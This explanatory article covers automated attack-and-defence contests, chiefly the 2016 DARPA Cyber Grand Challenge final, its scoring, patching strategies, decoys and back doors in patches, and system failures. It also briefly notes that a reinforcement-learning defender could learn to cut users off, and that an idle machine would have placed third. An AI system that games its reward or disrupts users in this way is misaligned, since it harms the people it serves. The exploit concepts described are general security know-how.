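# Machine-versus-machine exchanges in autonomous cyber competitions and research testbeds

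## How automated attack and defence are tested against each other

A machine-versus-machine cyber exchange is a contest or experiment in which automated systems attack and defend computer programs or networks without human intervention. The first large public one was the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US Department of Defense, held in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Lunge Technology's archive page for the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, describes it as the first capture-the-flag tournament with only computers as players. Capture the flag is a hacking contest in which teams score by taking hidden tokens called flags from target systems.

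DARPA later ran a second competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025. The competitors in both were cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find software flaws, prove they exist and repair them without human help. Defence researchers from five countries built the CAGE challenges, in which software learns to protect a simulated network. More recently, researchers have set language-model agents against each other. These agents are large language models that run tools and commands in a loop to pursue a goal.

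### Flaw, exploit, patch and availability

An exchange usually starts from a flaw, a mistake in a program that lets certain inputs make it misbehave. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example. A program asks for a last name and copies the answer into a space in memory that holds 20 characters, without checking the length. If someone enters a 24-character name, the extra characters overwrite the neighbouring memory, which is called a buffer overflow.

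The effect depends on what the neighbouring memory held and on how carefully the sender chose the surplus. Arbitrary characters will often just crash the program. But if that memory held the address of the next instruction to run, a sender who replaces it with a different address can make the program run commands of the sender's choice. An input that uses a flaw to make a program do what its owner did not intend is called an exploit. CISA's *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* (2025), an alert that the US cybersecurity agency issued with the FBI, describes buffer overflows like this one as still prevalent, although manufacturers have known effective remedies for some twenty years.

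Contests require a proof of vulnerability rather than a full break-in. This proof is an input submitted to a referee to show that a flaw is real, and the standard it must meet varies by contest. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' account of the 2016 scoring, explains that a plain crash did not count in the final. The input had to either crash the program with agreed values in the processor's registers, which represented a takeover, or leak four bytes of protected memory, which represented stealing a secret. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a crash could be enough.

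A patch is a change to a program meant to remove a flaw while keeping its functions. For the name service, the obvious patch refuses any name that is too long. The limit is easy to get slightly wrong because the programming language C stores an end marker after each piece of text. A space of 20 characters therefore has room for a name of only 19, and a patch that admits 20 still overruns by one. MITRE warns of such off-by-one errors. Generic defences also exist, such as a compiler option that makes the program detect the overflow as it runs and shut down. That may stop the takeover, but users still lose the service.

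The tests also measure availability, meaning how well and how fast a service still works after its defender has acted. Price and colleagues point out that a perfectly secure program is trivial to write, since a program that does nothing has no flaws to exploit. The organisers therefore sent each patched program many ordinary requests and compared its answers, running time and memory use with those of the original. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) treat passing tests as necessary but not sufficient in *SoK*, a review of what language models can do in vulnerability research. They count a patch as correct only if it removes the cause of the flaw without breaking the software.

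### The exchange loop

In a simplified exchange over the name service, the attacker sends an overlong name and takes control. The defender detects a crash, an odd request or an unfamiliar process. It can then restore the machine to a known good state, which removes the attacker but leaves the flaw in place, so the same input will work again. Or it can patch the program, which takes longer and may damage the service. After a patch, the attacker repeats its input, gets no result, and examines the new version. If the patch admits 20 characters instead of 19, one byte of overflow remains. The attacker can try to exploit this second flaw, which the defender must then detect and repair.

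Attacks and patches both reveal information to opponents. An attack delivers the exploit to its target, and a defender that records the traffic may be able to use the exploit against the attacker or others. This is called exploit reuse, or ricochet in the game-theory literature. It works well in contests because everyone runs the same services, so an attacker that has not patched its own copy is vulnerable to the same exploit. Comparing a patched program with the old version shows which lines changed. The rules of the 2016 final allowed both exploit reuse and patch comparison. According to Price and colleagues, each system could download the patched programs its rivals had submitted in the previous round, attack a particular rival, and learn whether the attack had worked.

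Ordinary software maintenance is much slower because people set the pace. Someone who finds a flaw commonly gives the maintainer 90 days to release a fix before publishing the details. Lbath and colleagues cite a measurement showing that a patch for client software can take more than six months to reach 90 percent of company machines. An automated exchange has these delays only if its designers add them.

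### How machines find flaws

The simplest method is fuzzing, which Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, broadly define as repeatedly running a program on generated inputs that may be malformed. The word dates from 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a program that produced streams of random characters. Modern fuzzers usually start with a few sample inputs, called seeds, as *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) describes. The fuzzer alters a seed, runs the target program on the result and records what happens. If the altered input produces new behaviour, such as reaching a new branch of the code, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. The goal is usually to make the program crash. A fuzzer would quickly overrun the space in the name service, because doubling the length of a seed such as "Smith" twice gives 20 characters, which do not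 fit with the end marker.

Fuzzing does badly on code that runs only for one exact value. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) gives the example of a program that doubles a number *x* and enters a certain branch only if the result is 12. Random guessing could take a very long time to find the right number. Symbolic execution treats *x* as an unknown, collects the condition 2*x* = 12, and uses a solver to find *x* = 6. However, each independent yes-or-no condition can double the number of paths to analyse, so *n* conditions give up to 2ⁿ paths, and thirty can give more than a billion. Developers therefore often combine the two methods, using the fuzzer to explore quickly and symbolic execution to supply an input when the fuzzer stops making progress.

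Language models add a third route, since they can read the source code and suggest where a flaw may lie. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AI Cyber Challenge, describes how most finalist teams combined models with fuzzers. The models picked out suspected flaws and tried to write inputs that would trigger them. Failed inputs often came close, so they were still useful as seeds for the fuzzer to alter. The models in turn used the fuzzer's records of which code it had reached to choose their next attempt. The teams also used models for repair. The model wrote a patch, the system rebuilt the program and ran the proof of vulnerability and other checks against it, and any failure went back to the model for another try.

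### How reward trains a defender

Unlike repairing a program, defending a network involves watching many machines and repeatedly deciding which to inspect, clean or cut off, with incomplete information. Reinforcement learning trains a program to do this by trial and error. At each step the program receives an observation and chooses an action, and a simulator returns a new observation and a numerical reward. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions from observations, that maximises the expected total reward over a run, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T. It does this by simulating many runs and adjusting the policy to favour actions that led to higher total reward.

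CAGE Challenge 4, organised by TTCP, a defence-research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, uses such a reward. Its simulated network has red agents that attack, blue agents that defend, and green agents that represent users. The blue agents start with zero points and can only lose them. They lose up to ten at a time when a user cannot work, when a user reaches a compromised service, or when a red agent disrupts a machine. Restoring a machine takes five time steps, during which its user cannot work, and users sometimes set off false alarms. A policy will therefore score badly if it restores a machine at every alarm or never restores any.

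A defender trained in this way learns about security only through these numbers. Without the penalty for users who cannot work, training would favour cutting users off whenever that kept the attacker out, which would be like protecting a program by making it do nothing. In setting the penalties, the designers in effect decide, once and in advance, how much disruption a defence is worth.

### Four test designs

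Organisers and researchers have put these parts together in four main ways, which differ in who can act on whom.

One way to test automated attack and defence against each other is to let rivals compete through a referee, the organisers' infrastructure that carries attacks and patches between competitors and scores them. In these attack-and-defence contests, every team runs the same services, protects its own and attacks its rivals'. The 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge took this form. According to DARPA's brochure for the event, *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, every attempt to capture a flag went through the referee, which mixed it in with its own tests of the service. A system that blocked suspicious requests therefore risked blocking legitimate ones and losing availability. Language-model agents have since played in such contests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches,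 Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes matches in which Balassone and colleagues deployed attacking and defending agents at the same time.

Rivals can also work on the same code without being able to attack each other, as they did in the AI Cyber Challenge. Each system ran in an isolated network with access to the competition's interface, the software needed to build the target programs, and the language models. The systems affected each other only through the scoring. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers tested each patch against the proofs of vulnerability from all teams. One team's discovery could therefore expose another team's weak patch, but neither system could respond to the other. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a finalist team's paper on its own system, contrasts the machine-on-machine defence of simplified programs in 2016 with the later contest's aim of securing open-source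 software in real use. The qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge was more like the AI Cyber Challenge than its own final, because the organisers ran each team's proofs against the other teams' patched programs and no system attacked a live opponent.

In CAGE Challenge 2 and the official scoring of CAGE Challenge 4, a trained defender faces a scripted attacker. The attacker may choose at random between strategies and try something else when an exploit fails, but its rules stay the same however often it loses. The defender has had many training runs in which to fit its policy to those rules, so a good score may partly reflect how well it has adapted to that particular script. Some researchers have let attackers learn as well, for example by training red and blue agents jointly.

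Some tests put two adaptive agents on one network, often a cyber range, which is an isolated set of real or virtual machines built for attack and defence exercises. In a conventional range, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call static, nobody responds to the attacker, and the network changes only when the attacker changes it. Their dynamic ranges add a language-model defender that closes weaknesses, watches for intrusions and responds while the attacker is still at work. They run the same scenario with and without the defender to estimate the defender's effect. Because attacks don't have to pass through a referee, the two agents can affect each other and the network in ways the designers did not list beforehand.

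### Acting without approval

Lbath and colleagues rank how far a system can work without human help on a scale modelled on the levels of driving automation. At the third-highest level, a system plans and runs a task itself, but a person still prepares each target or steps in when the system gets stuck. At the second-highest, it completes the task on a given target without intervention. At the highest, it also chooses its own targets. Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the level. They find that by October 2025 language-model agents had reached the second-highest level in discovering, proving and patching flaws in real software. The scale covers vulnerability research, not intrusion into networks, but the same distinction applies to intrusion. In the competitions and test networks considered here, people chose the targets and wrote the rules, then let the systems run.

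This section uses the cases to examine what happens when such systems interact without a person approving each move. A defender might do more damage to its own service than the attacker does. Attacks might spread as others reuse them, or each side's changes might provoke further changes by the other. The systems might also mostly fail to respond to each other. The answer matters for states, which may come to run automated attack and defence against one another with no referee. CAGE Challenge 4 is set in such a conflict, with the fictional nation of Guilder attacking a drone base belonging to its rival, Florin, but both sides' software runs in one simulator under rules that a single organiser wrote.

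## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge final, in which seven machines attacked one another

Seven cyber reasoning systems competed on stage in the 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA (2016) lists the systems and their teams as Mayhem (ForAllSecure), Xandra (TECHx), Mechanical Phish (Shellphish), Rubeus (Deep Red), Galactica (CodeJitsu), Jima (CSDS) and Crspy (disekt). Play lasted a little over nine hours. Lunge Technology counts 96 rounds, while *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) counts 95. That article is the most detailed inside account of the event, but it was written by the hackers from the University of California at Santa Barbara who built Mechanical Phish, so it is also their own explanation of why they came third.

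### The machines and the challenge programs

*Mechanical Phish*, a later article by the same team (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), reports that DARPA gave each team a rack of 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores and 16 terabytes of memory. An air gap separated the racks from outside networks. The builders sat on couches within sight of the stage and could not intervene.

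The organisers used 82 challenge programs, most of them small network services, with flaws planted by their authors. The programs were new to the competing systems, which received only the compiled machine code. Compiled code is harder to analyse than source code. A program could enter play in any round and stayed for at least ten rounds. Up to 30 could be active at once.

All the programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA created for the competition. It had only seven system calls, the requests a program can make of its operating system. They let a program stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, obtain memory, release memory, and get random numbers. Linux has more than 300. DECREE programs also couldn't store data in files. Having few calls helped because symbolic execution needs a model of what each one does. Many members of Team Shellphish thought this simplification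 did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the time. It also means that the results provide little evidence of how the same machines would have handled ordinary software.

### One round, step by step

The systems submitted their exploits, patches and network filters to the referee through a single interface. Rounds lasted at least five minutes and averaged about five minutes and 45 seconds.

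Suppose that in round 20 Mayhem submits an exploit for use against all six rivals, and Xandra submits a patch for the same program. Exploits went live one round after submission, so in round 21 the referee runs Mayhem's exploit against every rival except Xandra, whose service is offline because submitting a patch took a service down for one round. During that round the patching team could neither attack others on that program nor be attacked on it, and every rival could download the patched version. In round 22 Xandra's patch goes live, and the referee runs Mayhem's exploit against it for the first time and reports whether the exploit succeeded. If it failed, Mayhem can prepare a different one for Xandra alone.

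Network filters, which block traffic matching a given pattern, followed the same timetable as patches and cost the same round of downtime.

This timetable limited how fast any exchange could go. Even a defender that recognised an attack immediately and patched the flaw within seconds had to wait out the rest of the round and then a full round of downtime, roughly six to twelve minutes in total. According to Price and colleagues, the referee also limited each system to ten attacks per round against each service of each rival, so it could not win by flooding an opponent with traffic.

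### How the referee scored a round

For each program in each round, a team's score was

score = availability × security × evaluation

and the final score was the sum over all programs and rounds. Availability ran from 0 for a broken service to 100 for a perfect one. The referee marked functions and performance separately and used the lower mark. A patched program could take 5 percent more running time or memory, or 20 percent more file space, without penalty. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the service in that round and 1 if at least one did. Evaluation was 1 + *k*/6, where *k* is the number of rivals against which the team's own exploit succeeded.

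If a team's service works perfectly, its exploit succeeds against two of its six rivals, and no rival exploits it, the team earns 100 × 2 × (1 + 2/6), or about 267 points. If one rival exploits it in the same round, its security falls to 1 and the team earns about 133. If instead a slow patch has cut its availability to 80, the team earns about 213. In the round after it submits a new patch, the team earns nothing for that program.

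The scoring formula rewarded keeping a service running far more than it rewarded any single attack. A team that did nothing and that nobody exploited earned 200 points. Exploiting one more rival added at most 33 points, while a team that went offline for a patch usually lost 200 or more.

DARPA did not publish the formula that converted slower running times into lower scores, because it did not want teams to design their systems around it. Teams had to estimate the penalty from short practice sessions. Price and colleagues later concluded that this secrecy created too much ambiguity and led some teams to model the performance measure incorrectly.

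### What the machines could see of each other

Each system received most of the network traffic to its own services, including every exploit that rivals launched at them. It also received notice of crashes in its own programs, data on how its patches affected availability, and every team's total score for the round. It could read its rivals' patched programs and filter rules.

The systems received no notice when a rival exploited them, and a crash was only an unreliable sign of an attack. Wiens (2017), in *CGC Wrapup Video*, explains that a team with good instrumentation could replay the recorded traffic on its own copy of a program and pick out the successful exploits. Wiens, who helped analyse the event's data, confirms that teams reused rivals' exploits this way. Team Shellphish found such replay difficult because the programs behaved in complicated ways. The team also could not tell whether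 a rival already had an exploit for a given program, so it had Mechanical Phish attack as early and as often as possible.

The organisers published patched programs so that teams could not protect themselves simply by rearranging a program and leaving the flaw inside. However, teams could add code to their patches that crashed an analysis tool, slowed it down or used up its memory, and Team Shellphish had found such code easy to write. Its system, Mechanical Phish, therefore ran its heavy analysis only on the original programs. For rivals' patched versions, it used a quick check that corrected memory addresses when a patch had merely moved things around.

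Shellphish knew of no team that analysed rivals' patches more thoroughly. Price and colleagues, who had the full data, found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that a rival's patch had accidentally introduced. So there is little sign that attackers defeated patches by examining the patched programs.

### Measures aimed at rival machines

Mechanical Phish added defences of this kind to its patches. Some of the added code checked whether the program was running in an emulator, a tool that imitates a computer's hardware for analysis, and made one widely used emulator hang. Other code gave symbolic execution an enormous number of paths to explore. The patches also contained fake weaknesses that looked like easy ways to steal protected memory but gave a rival's exploit generator nothing usable.

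A system could in principle submit a rival's patched program as its own, so Mechanical Phish put a back door in every patch. To open it, an attacker had to solve a puzzle within the time limit of an attack, and only Mechanical Phish carried a table of precomputed answers. Several teams inserted back doors, but Price and colleagues report that no system copied a patch containing one.

Rubeus's decoy had a clearer effect. Its patched programs contained what looked like a simple buffer overflow, which could be reached in common analysis tools but not on the competition's own hardware. According to Wiens, when Rubeus added the decoy to a service that rivals were already exploiting, they switched to attacking the decoy and stopped scoring, although the original flaw was still there. Those attackers must have run some automatic analysis on patched programs, and what Shellphish had worried about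 happened to them.

One team built its exploits to enter an endless loop after scoring. The loop used processor time on the victim's machine and could slow its other services, lowering their availability scores without any obvious cause. The organisers had blocked flooding but had not foreseen this method, and they did not measure whether it changed any scores.

Teams also sent attacks that had almost no chance of working, since failed attacks carried no penalty and the useless traffic gave rivals more to analyse. One system randomly guessed the contents of protected memory and was right once. On at least two occasions, it replaced a working exploit with one of these guesses and stopped scoring.

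Mechanical Phish's patches included anti-analysis code that made an emulator hang. The organisers' live display ran on the same emulator and froze while showing an attack on one of the patched programs, though nobody had aimed the code at the display.

### The results

DARPA confirmed the first two places the next morning and the third on August 7, after further checks. The top three teams won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. Team Shellphish compiled the figures below from the released data. The last column shows how often rivals exploited each system, with each program counted once per round.

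| System | Final score | Flags captured | Programs it exploited | Programs on which rivals exploited it | Program-rounds lost to exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | 16 | 160 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | 14 | 61 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | 12 | 68 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | 15 | 87 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | 16 | 104 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | 18 | 189 |
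| Crspy | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | 17 | 127 |

Success in attack hardly predicted the final order. Mechanical Phish captured more than twice as many flags as Mayhem but finished more than 15,000 points behind. At 33 points each, Mechanical Phish's 402 flags were worth at most about 13,400 points, or about 5 percent of its total. Jima captured 22 flags and beat Crspy, which captured 210. Xandra came second with a balanced record. *Xandra*, its builders' paper, ranks it first in security, second in availability and fourth in evaluation.

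The machines also found fewer exploitable flaws than their builders had expected. According to Price and colleagues, competitors demonstrated flaws in only 20 of the 82 programs.

Measurement error may have decided some of the places. No patch could be live in a program's first round, so all teams should have received the same availability mark, but their averages ranged from 98.2 percent for Shellphish to 99.9 percent for CSDS. Team Shellphish calculates that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest teams would offset a score difference of 3.2 percent, more than the gap between second and third place. Mayhem's lead was too large for the error to have changed the winner. Outsiders cannot fully check the marks because, as Stortz (2017) pointed out in *DARPA CGC Recap*, the public data lacked both the scoring code and the core of the operating system used in the final.

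### Two programs followed across rounds

The public archive lists attacks on each program round by round. One program, Cromulence's *CROMU 00096*, was in play from about round 4 to round 27 and imitated a well-known flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons. Cromulence describes the program's weakness as an off-by-one error that is hard to find and moderately hard to patch.

Jima, Rubeus and Mayhem attacked the program from round 4 and failed. In round 9 Mayhem's exploit began to work, but only against Galactica and Jima. It failed against Crspy, Mechanical Phish and Xandra, which had put defences in place by round 6, before any exploit had worked. Mayhem had a defence on its own copy by round 11. Galactica lost 14 rounds in a row, well over an hour of play, before a defence stopped the attacks in round 23. Jima never stopped them, and Mayhem repeated the same attack against it in every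 round until the program left play.

Yan's *Challenge Information* describes the other program, in play from round 56 to round 70, as a text game in which the player helps a character called Bob escape from inside a computer program. The game had a classic buffer overflow and also leaked the contents of its memory through coloured lights in Bob's room, with green standing for 1 and white for 0. Before running, the program checked whether anyone had altered its code, so careless patching was risky.

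| Rounds | What happened |
|---|---|
| 57 | Galactica and Xandra each exploit all six rivals, including each other |
| 58–59 | Xandra's attacks on Galactica fail; Mechanical Phish has a defence from round 59 |
| 60–61 | Rubeus also has a working defence; Galactica is vulnerable to Xandra again |
| 62 | Attacks on Mechanical Phish still fail; the archive lists none on Rubeus |
| 63 | Every defence has gone; Mechanical Phish joins the attackers and exploits all six rivals |
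| 64–70 | Crspy joins too; four systems each exploit all six rivals in every round |

The program's self-check may explain why the defences disappeared. Mechanical Phish patched a program by rewriting all of it and adding general protections. If these changes tripped the check, the game would have stopped working and its availability would have dropped. Mechanical Phish would then have followed its rules by restoring the original program and never patching it again. Yan thought the program was easy to repair, either by switching off the check or by shortening the one input that overflowed. Mechanical Phish could do neither, because its builders had not finished the component for patching specific flaws.

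In each of the last seven rounds, the four attackers, Galactica, Xandra, Mechanical Phish and Crspy, had an evaluation score of 2 and a security score of 1. With full availability, each earned 200 points, the same as if nobody had attacked. The attacks halved the scores of Mayhem, Rubeus and Jima, which had no working exploit, to 100.

Although the attackers joined one after another, Mechanical Phish probably did not copy its exploit from an earlier one, because a fault had stopped it from analysing traffic long before round 57. Crspy may have copied an exploit or found one itself. In an online discussion of the data, the security researcher Dave Aitel complained that letting the machines see each other's attacks made it impossible to tell which discoveries were their own.

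### A four-step duel, and a flaw outside the plan

*DARPA CGC Recap* (Wiens, 2017) describes the clearest case of two machines reacting to each other. The attacker used a buffer overflow to steal protected memory and disguised the address it was reading from. In the shortest possible time, the defender submitted a patch that stopped the program from running code placed in the overflowed area. The attacker then rebuilt its exploit from fragments of code already in the program, which got past the patch but left the memory address undisguised. The defender responded with a simple filter that blocked traffic containing the start of that address, which stopped the attack.

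Wiens adds that the exchange took less time than very good human hackers would need to land the first exploit, at least with unfamiliar tools and under stress. But he stresses that nobody knows why either machine acted as it did. The patch was part of a standard set of changes that the defending team applied to some programs, so the defender might have submitted it without detecting an attack. Some teams could not explain their own systems' actions afterwards, because the systems kept too few records or had too many interacting parts. Computerworld reported that the machines followed preset policies and did not learn during play. The two machines may therefore have only appeared to respond to each other while each followed its own fixed rules.

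Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Win Attests to Benefits of Automated Security in DARPA Competition* (2016) reported that the systems had found and defended against an unknown vulnerability that was not part of the game. In support, it quoted the organiser describing a machine that took five minutes to find and patch a flaw in a program it had never been shown. Every program in the final was new to the machines, so this does not establish that the flaw was new to the organisers.

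There is better evidence that unplanned flaws existed. Wiens writes that not all successful exploits used the flaws the authors had planted, although he could not recall how many did. Neither source describes how rivals responded to an unplanned flaw. The four-step exchange shows a response, but Wiens does not present it as a response to an unplanned flaw.

### What broke during the game

Mayhem led for most of the contest and then largely stopped acting, though sources differ on when. *CGC Wrapup Video* (Nighswander, 2017) puts the start of its decline at about round 30. Team Shellphish says Mayhem captured its last flag in round 49, although Shellphish's own count credits Mayhem with two more after the first 49 rounds. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reports a crash more than halfway through. These accounts could all be true if the system weakened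 gradually before it failed. The archive entry for Yan's program is consistent with a long outage. It shows that between rounds 57 and 70 Mayhem launched no attack on the program, while rivals exploited Mayhem's copy in every round.

Mayhem could still win because an idle system kept earning points. Its services stayed online, most programs never faced a working exploit, and it lost no further rounds to patching. It patched only ten programs in the whole game. Team Shellphish calculated that a machine that did nothing from the start would have come third.

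Mechanical Phish kept running but lost several of its abilities. A scheduling error made it download all recorded traffic every minute, and as the traffic grew, the download soon took longer than the time allowed. It therefore analysed traffic only for the first 15 rounds and had little chance to reuse rivals' exploits after that. A stray line of code stopped it from attacking challenges made up of several programs. It found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15 of them.

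Mechanical Phish's worst chain of errors began with a patch in round 39. Over the next two rounds, the performance scores of all its other patched programs fell sharply. Following its rules, it withdrew every patch, which caused more downtime and reopened the old flaws. Team Shellphish attributes the drop to interference between the referee's measurements. Price and colleagues describe what may be the same incident, without naming the team, and trace it to the team's own machine, where one service used so much processor time that it slowed the others. On either account, a local problem triggered an automatic rule that removed sound patches across the whole system without any action by an attacker.

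Another unnamed system usually patched a program only after signs of a successful attack. If the patch broke the service, the system left it broken despite reports that availability had fallen to zero, because its builders had removed the code for handling such reports shortly before the contest. Such a patch lost the system more points than the attack had, since an exploited service still earned half its points.

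Rubeus may also have lost time to repairs. The archive lists no attacks on its copy of the Windows-style program in rounds 26 and 27, although rivals attacked every other team's copy. Under the rules, this would happen if Rubeus had taken the program offline to replace it. It would have done so even though no recorded attack on that copy had succeeded.

Teams had little chance to find such faults beforehand. DARPA's practice sessions started without warning and usually lasted about 30 minutes, or five rounds, so a system could get through every session and still fail after running for several hours.

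### Mayhem against human teams

The winning machine next played against people in DEF CON's capture the flag, a leading contest for human hackers. The organisers had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge's format for 2016 so that the machine could take part. Play began on August 5 and lasted about 48 hours.

Shellphish had also qualified as a human team and used Mechanical Phish as an assistant. The system started its own search from the ways its human teammates had used a program, which led it to parts of the code it could not otherwise reach. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from Mechanical Phish.

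Mayhem entered as its own team and finished last. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, had expected automation to have an advantage in the first few minutes but had said that any finish other than last would be shocking.

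## Why a machine that did nothing would have come third in 2016

Mayhem won the 2016 final even though it was largely inactive for much of the second half. Under the scoring formula, an unmodified program with full availability earned 200 points in a round if no rival exploited it and 100 if one did. The public score files can therefore be used to estimate what a machine would have earned by never submitting a patch, a filter or an exploit. One recalculation puts the total at 258,500 points, and another, by Team Shellphish, puts it at 255,678. Both are higher than the 254,452 points that earned Mechanical Phish third place.

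### Two ways to score an idle machine

The higher figure is based on the score files, which cover 96 rounds, numbered 0 to 95, with 10 to 15 programs in play at a time. Counting each program once for every round it was in play gives 1,422 program-rounds, in which an idle machine that was never exploited would have scored 284,400 points. In 259 of those program-rounds, about 18 percent, an exploit succeeded against at least one competitor and would presumably have worked on an unpatched copy too. Subtracting 100 points for each of these leaves 258,500.

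Team Shellphish used a harsher rule, counting a program as exploited from the first successful attack on any team until the program left play, even in rounds when no attack succeeded. This is probably more realistic, since attacks sometimes stopped working only because rivals had patched, which an idle machine would not have done.

Other differences may also contribute to the gap of 2,822 points. Team Shellphish's result is not a multiple of 100, so the team presumably used measured availability marks, while the simple count assumes perfect ones. The team also describes the game as having 95 rounds. Leaving out either the first or the last round, each worth about 2,000 points to an idle machine, would explain most of the gap, but the team does not say whether it did this.

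On either figure, an idle machine would have outscored five of the seven finalists, all except Mayhem and Xandra.

### Mayhem's quiet rounds

Mayhem's own scores provide a rough check on these estimates. By the end of round 29, it had earned 11,701 points more than the simple count gives an idle machine. Over the remaining 66 rounds, it earned 159 fewer than the idle machine's count. Its score equalled the idle score in every round from 71 to 94.

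This was enough to protect its lead. Although Mayhem had almost stopped, it earned 125,028 points from round 50 to the end, and only Xandra, with 126,566, earned more. The other five machines earned less even though they were still patching and attacking.

Vamosi interviewed Mayhem's builders about the failure in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*. They suspected that data had arrived faster than the machine could process it. Around round 60 it was sending submissions meant for round 58, and the referee rejected them. The team asked to restart the machine, but the organisers refused because the final had to run without human help. Alex Rebert, the team's leader, later said that because rivals were using few exploits, being down and not patching "was actually, a pretty good strategy".

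### What a patch had to earn back

The main drawback of patching was that it took the service offline for a round. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016), a patch submitted as early as possible took the service offline in a new program's third round and went live in the fourth. DARPA planned to keep every program in play for at least ten rounds but did not tell the machines when it would remove one. A defender that patched at once could therefore count on benefiting from the patch for only seven rounds.

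The following break-even example is an illustration worked from the rules, and neither the organisers nor the teams published it. Suppose that an exploit would succeed against the unpatched program with probability *p* in any given round, and that a flawless patch would be live for *n* rounds. The offline round costs 200 − 100*p* points on average, which is what the unpatched program would have earned. The patch then saves 100*p* points in each later round. It breaks even when

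100*pn* = 200 − 100*p*, or *p* = 2/(*n* + 1)

| Rounds with the patch live | Chance of a successful exploit per round needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 7 | 25% |
| 9 | 20% |
| 19 | 10% |

If a rival is already exploiting the program and will continue, the defender loses only 100 points in the offline round and regains them in the patch's first live round. After seven live rounds, the defender is 600 points ahead. If no attack ever comes, patching loses the defender 200 points.

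Real patches could also slow the service down. If a patch cuts availability to 90, it loses 20 points in every round without an exploit. It then cannot make up for its lost round unless the chance of an exploit is above 20 percent, however long the program stays in play. The actual rate was about 18 percent. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes the same judgement in Mayhem. If a patch added 5 percent overhead, fielding the flawed original might be better unless the team thought someone was attacking.

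Teams had one way to reduce this overhead. The organisers had padded each program with an unnecessary PDF file and code that performed a calculation on it at startup. A patch could usually remove both, which freed time and memory for defences. Price and colleagues found that many patched programs used noticeably fewer resources than the originals. Teams had no comparable way to avoid the offline round.

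The rule also made it useful to trigger false alarms in rivals. A machine lost 100 points in a round if a rival exploited it, but 200 if it patched needlessly. Rebert told Vamosi that when Mayhem could crash a program but not exploit it, it sent the crash anyway to try to make rivals patch. He did not say how often this worked.

### Four patching strategies

Team Shellphish had considered four strategies for Mechanical Phish before the final.

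- **Never patch.** This avoids downtime and broken services but leaves every flaw open.
- **Patch when exploited.** The team thought this was the best strategy in principle, but it could not reliably tell when an attack had succeeded.
- **Patch after attacking.** The machine first uses its own exploit, then patches on the assumption that rivals may copy it.
- **Always patch.** This makes sense if rivals will exploit most programs.

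According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, the team decided a few hours before the start to always patch. It assumed that rivals would exploit about 70 percent of the programs, roughly the share that competitors had crashed in the qualifying round and roughly the share of DARPA's sample programs that Mechanical Phish could exploit in practice. If the chance of an exploit in each round had been 70 percent, a flawless patch that was live for seven rounds would have saved the team 490 points and lost it an average of 130.

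If Mechanical Phish had no exploit ready by a program's second round, it patched the program immediately. Otherwise it waited one round so that its exploit could run first. But competitors exploited only 20 of the 82 programs.

Team Shellphish later recalculated its score under other strategies, using the same rule for exploited programs as in its idle estimate.

| Strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
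| Always patch (actual result) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Do nothing | 255,678 | 3rd |
| Never patch, but attack | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch after attacking | 271,506 | 1st |

Never patching would have added 12,613 points and $250,000 in prize money. Patching after attacking would have added 17,054 points and $1,250,000, enough to beat Mayhem by 1,464 points. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues call this second strategy "patch-if-exploited", but the machine's own exploit triggers the patch, not a rival's attack.

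The high score for patching only the programs a machine had exploited itself makes sense, because its own success was a good guide to which programs were in danger. Mechanical Phish exploited 15 of the 20 programs that anyone exploited. Patching only those 15 would have protected most of the programs under attack while leaving the ones nobody attacked online. Mayhem's builders reasoned similarly that if their machine found a flaw within seconds, others would find it too, so they were more willing to patch it.

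Price and colleagues also conclude that patching in response to successful attacks would have scored higher than patching in advance. They suggest that early patching can be better in a game where attackers exploit many services, because it avoids the first round of losses.

### Why always patching did so badly

The offline round was only part of the problem. At the actual rate of 18 percent, a flawless patch needed about ten live rounds to recover the points lost while the program was offline, and the average program stayed in play for about 17 rounds. A machine that patched every program once, early and without faults might therefore have scored slightly more than one that never patched.

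Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 of the 82 programs, then withdrew 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they made it too slow, a failure rate of 22 percent. The rate had been below 2 percent in trials on programs from the qualifying round, so the team had stopped testing patches for performance and function.

A timing error also made the machine submit several different patches for the same program, each of which took the program offline for another round. It made 107 submissions, one fewer than Galactica, which made the most. Team Shellphish puts the loss from offline rounds alone at about 17,000 points. The mass withdrawal of patches that began after round 39 also hurt the machine's score. From round 40 to round 42, Mechanical Phish earned 3,808 points, while an idle machine would have earned 8,700.

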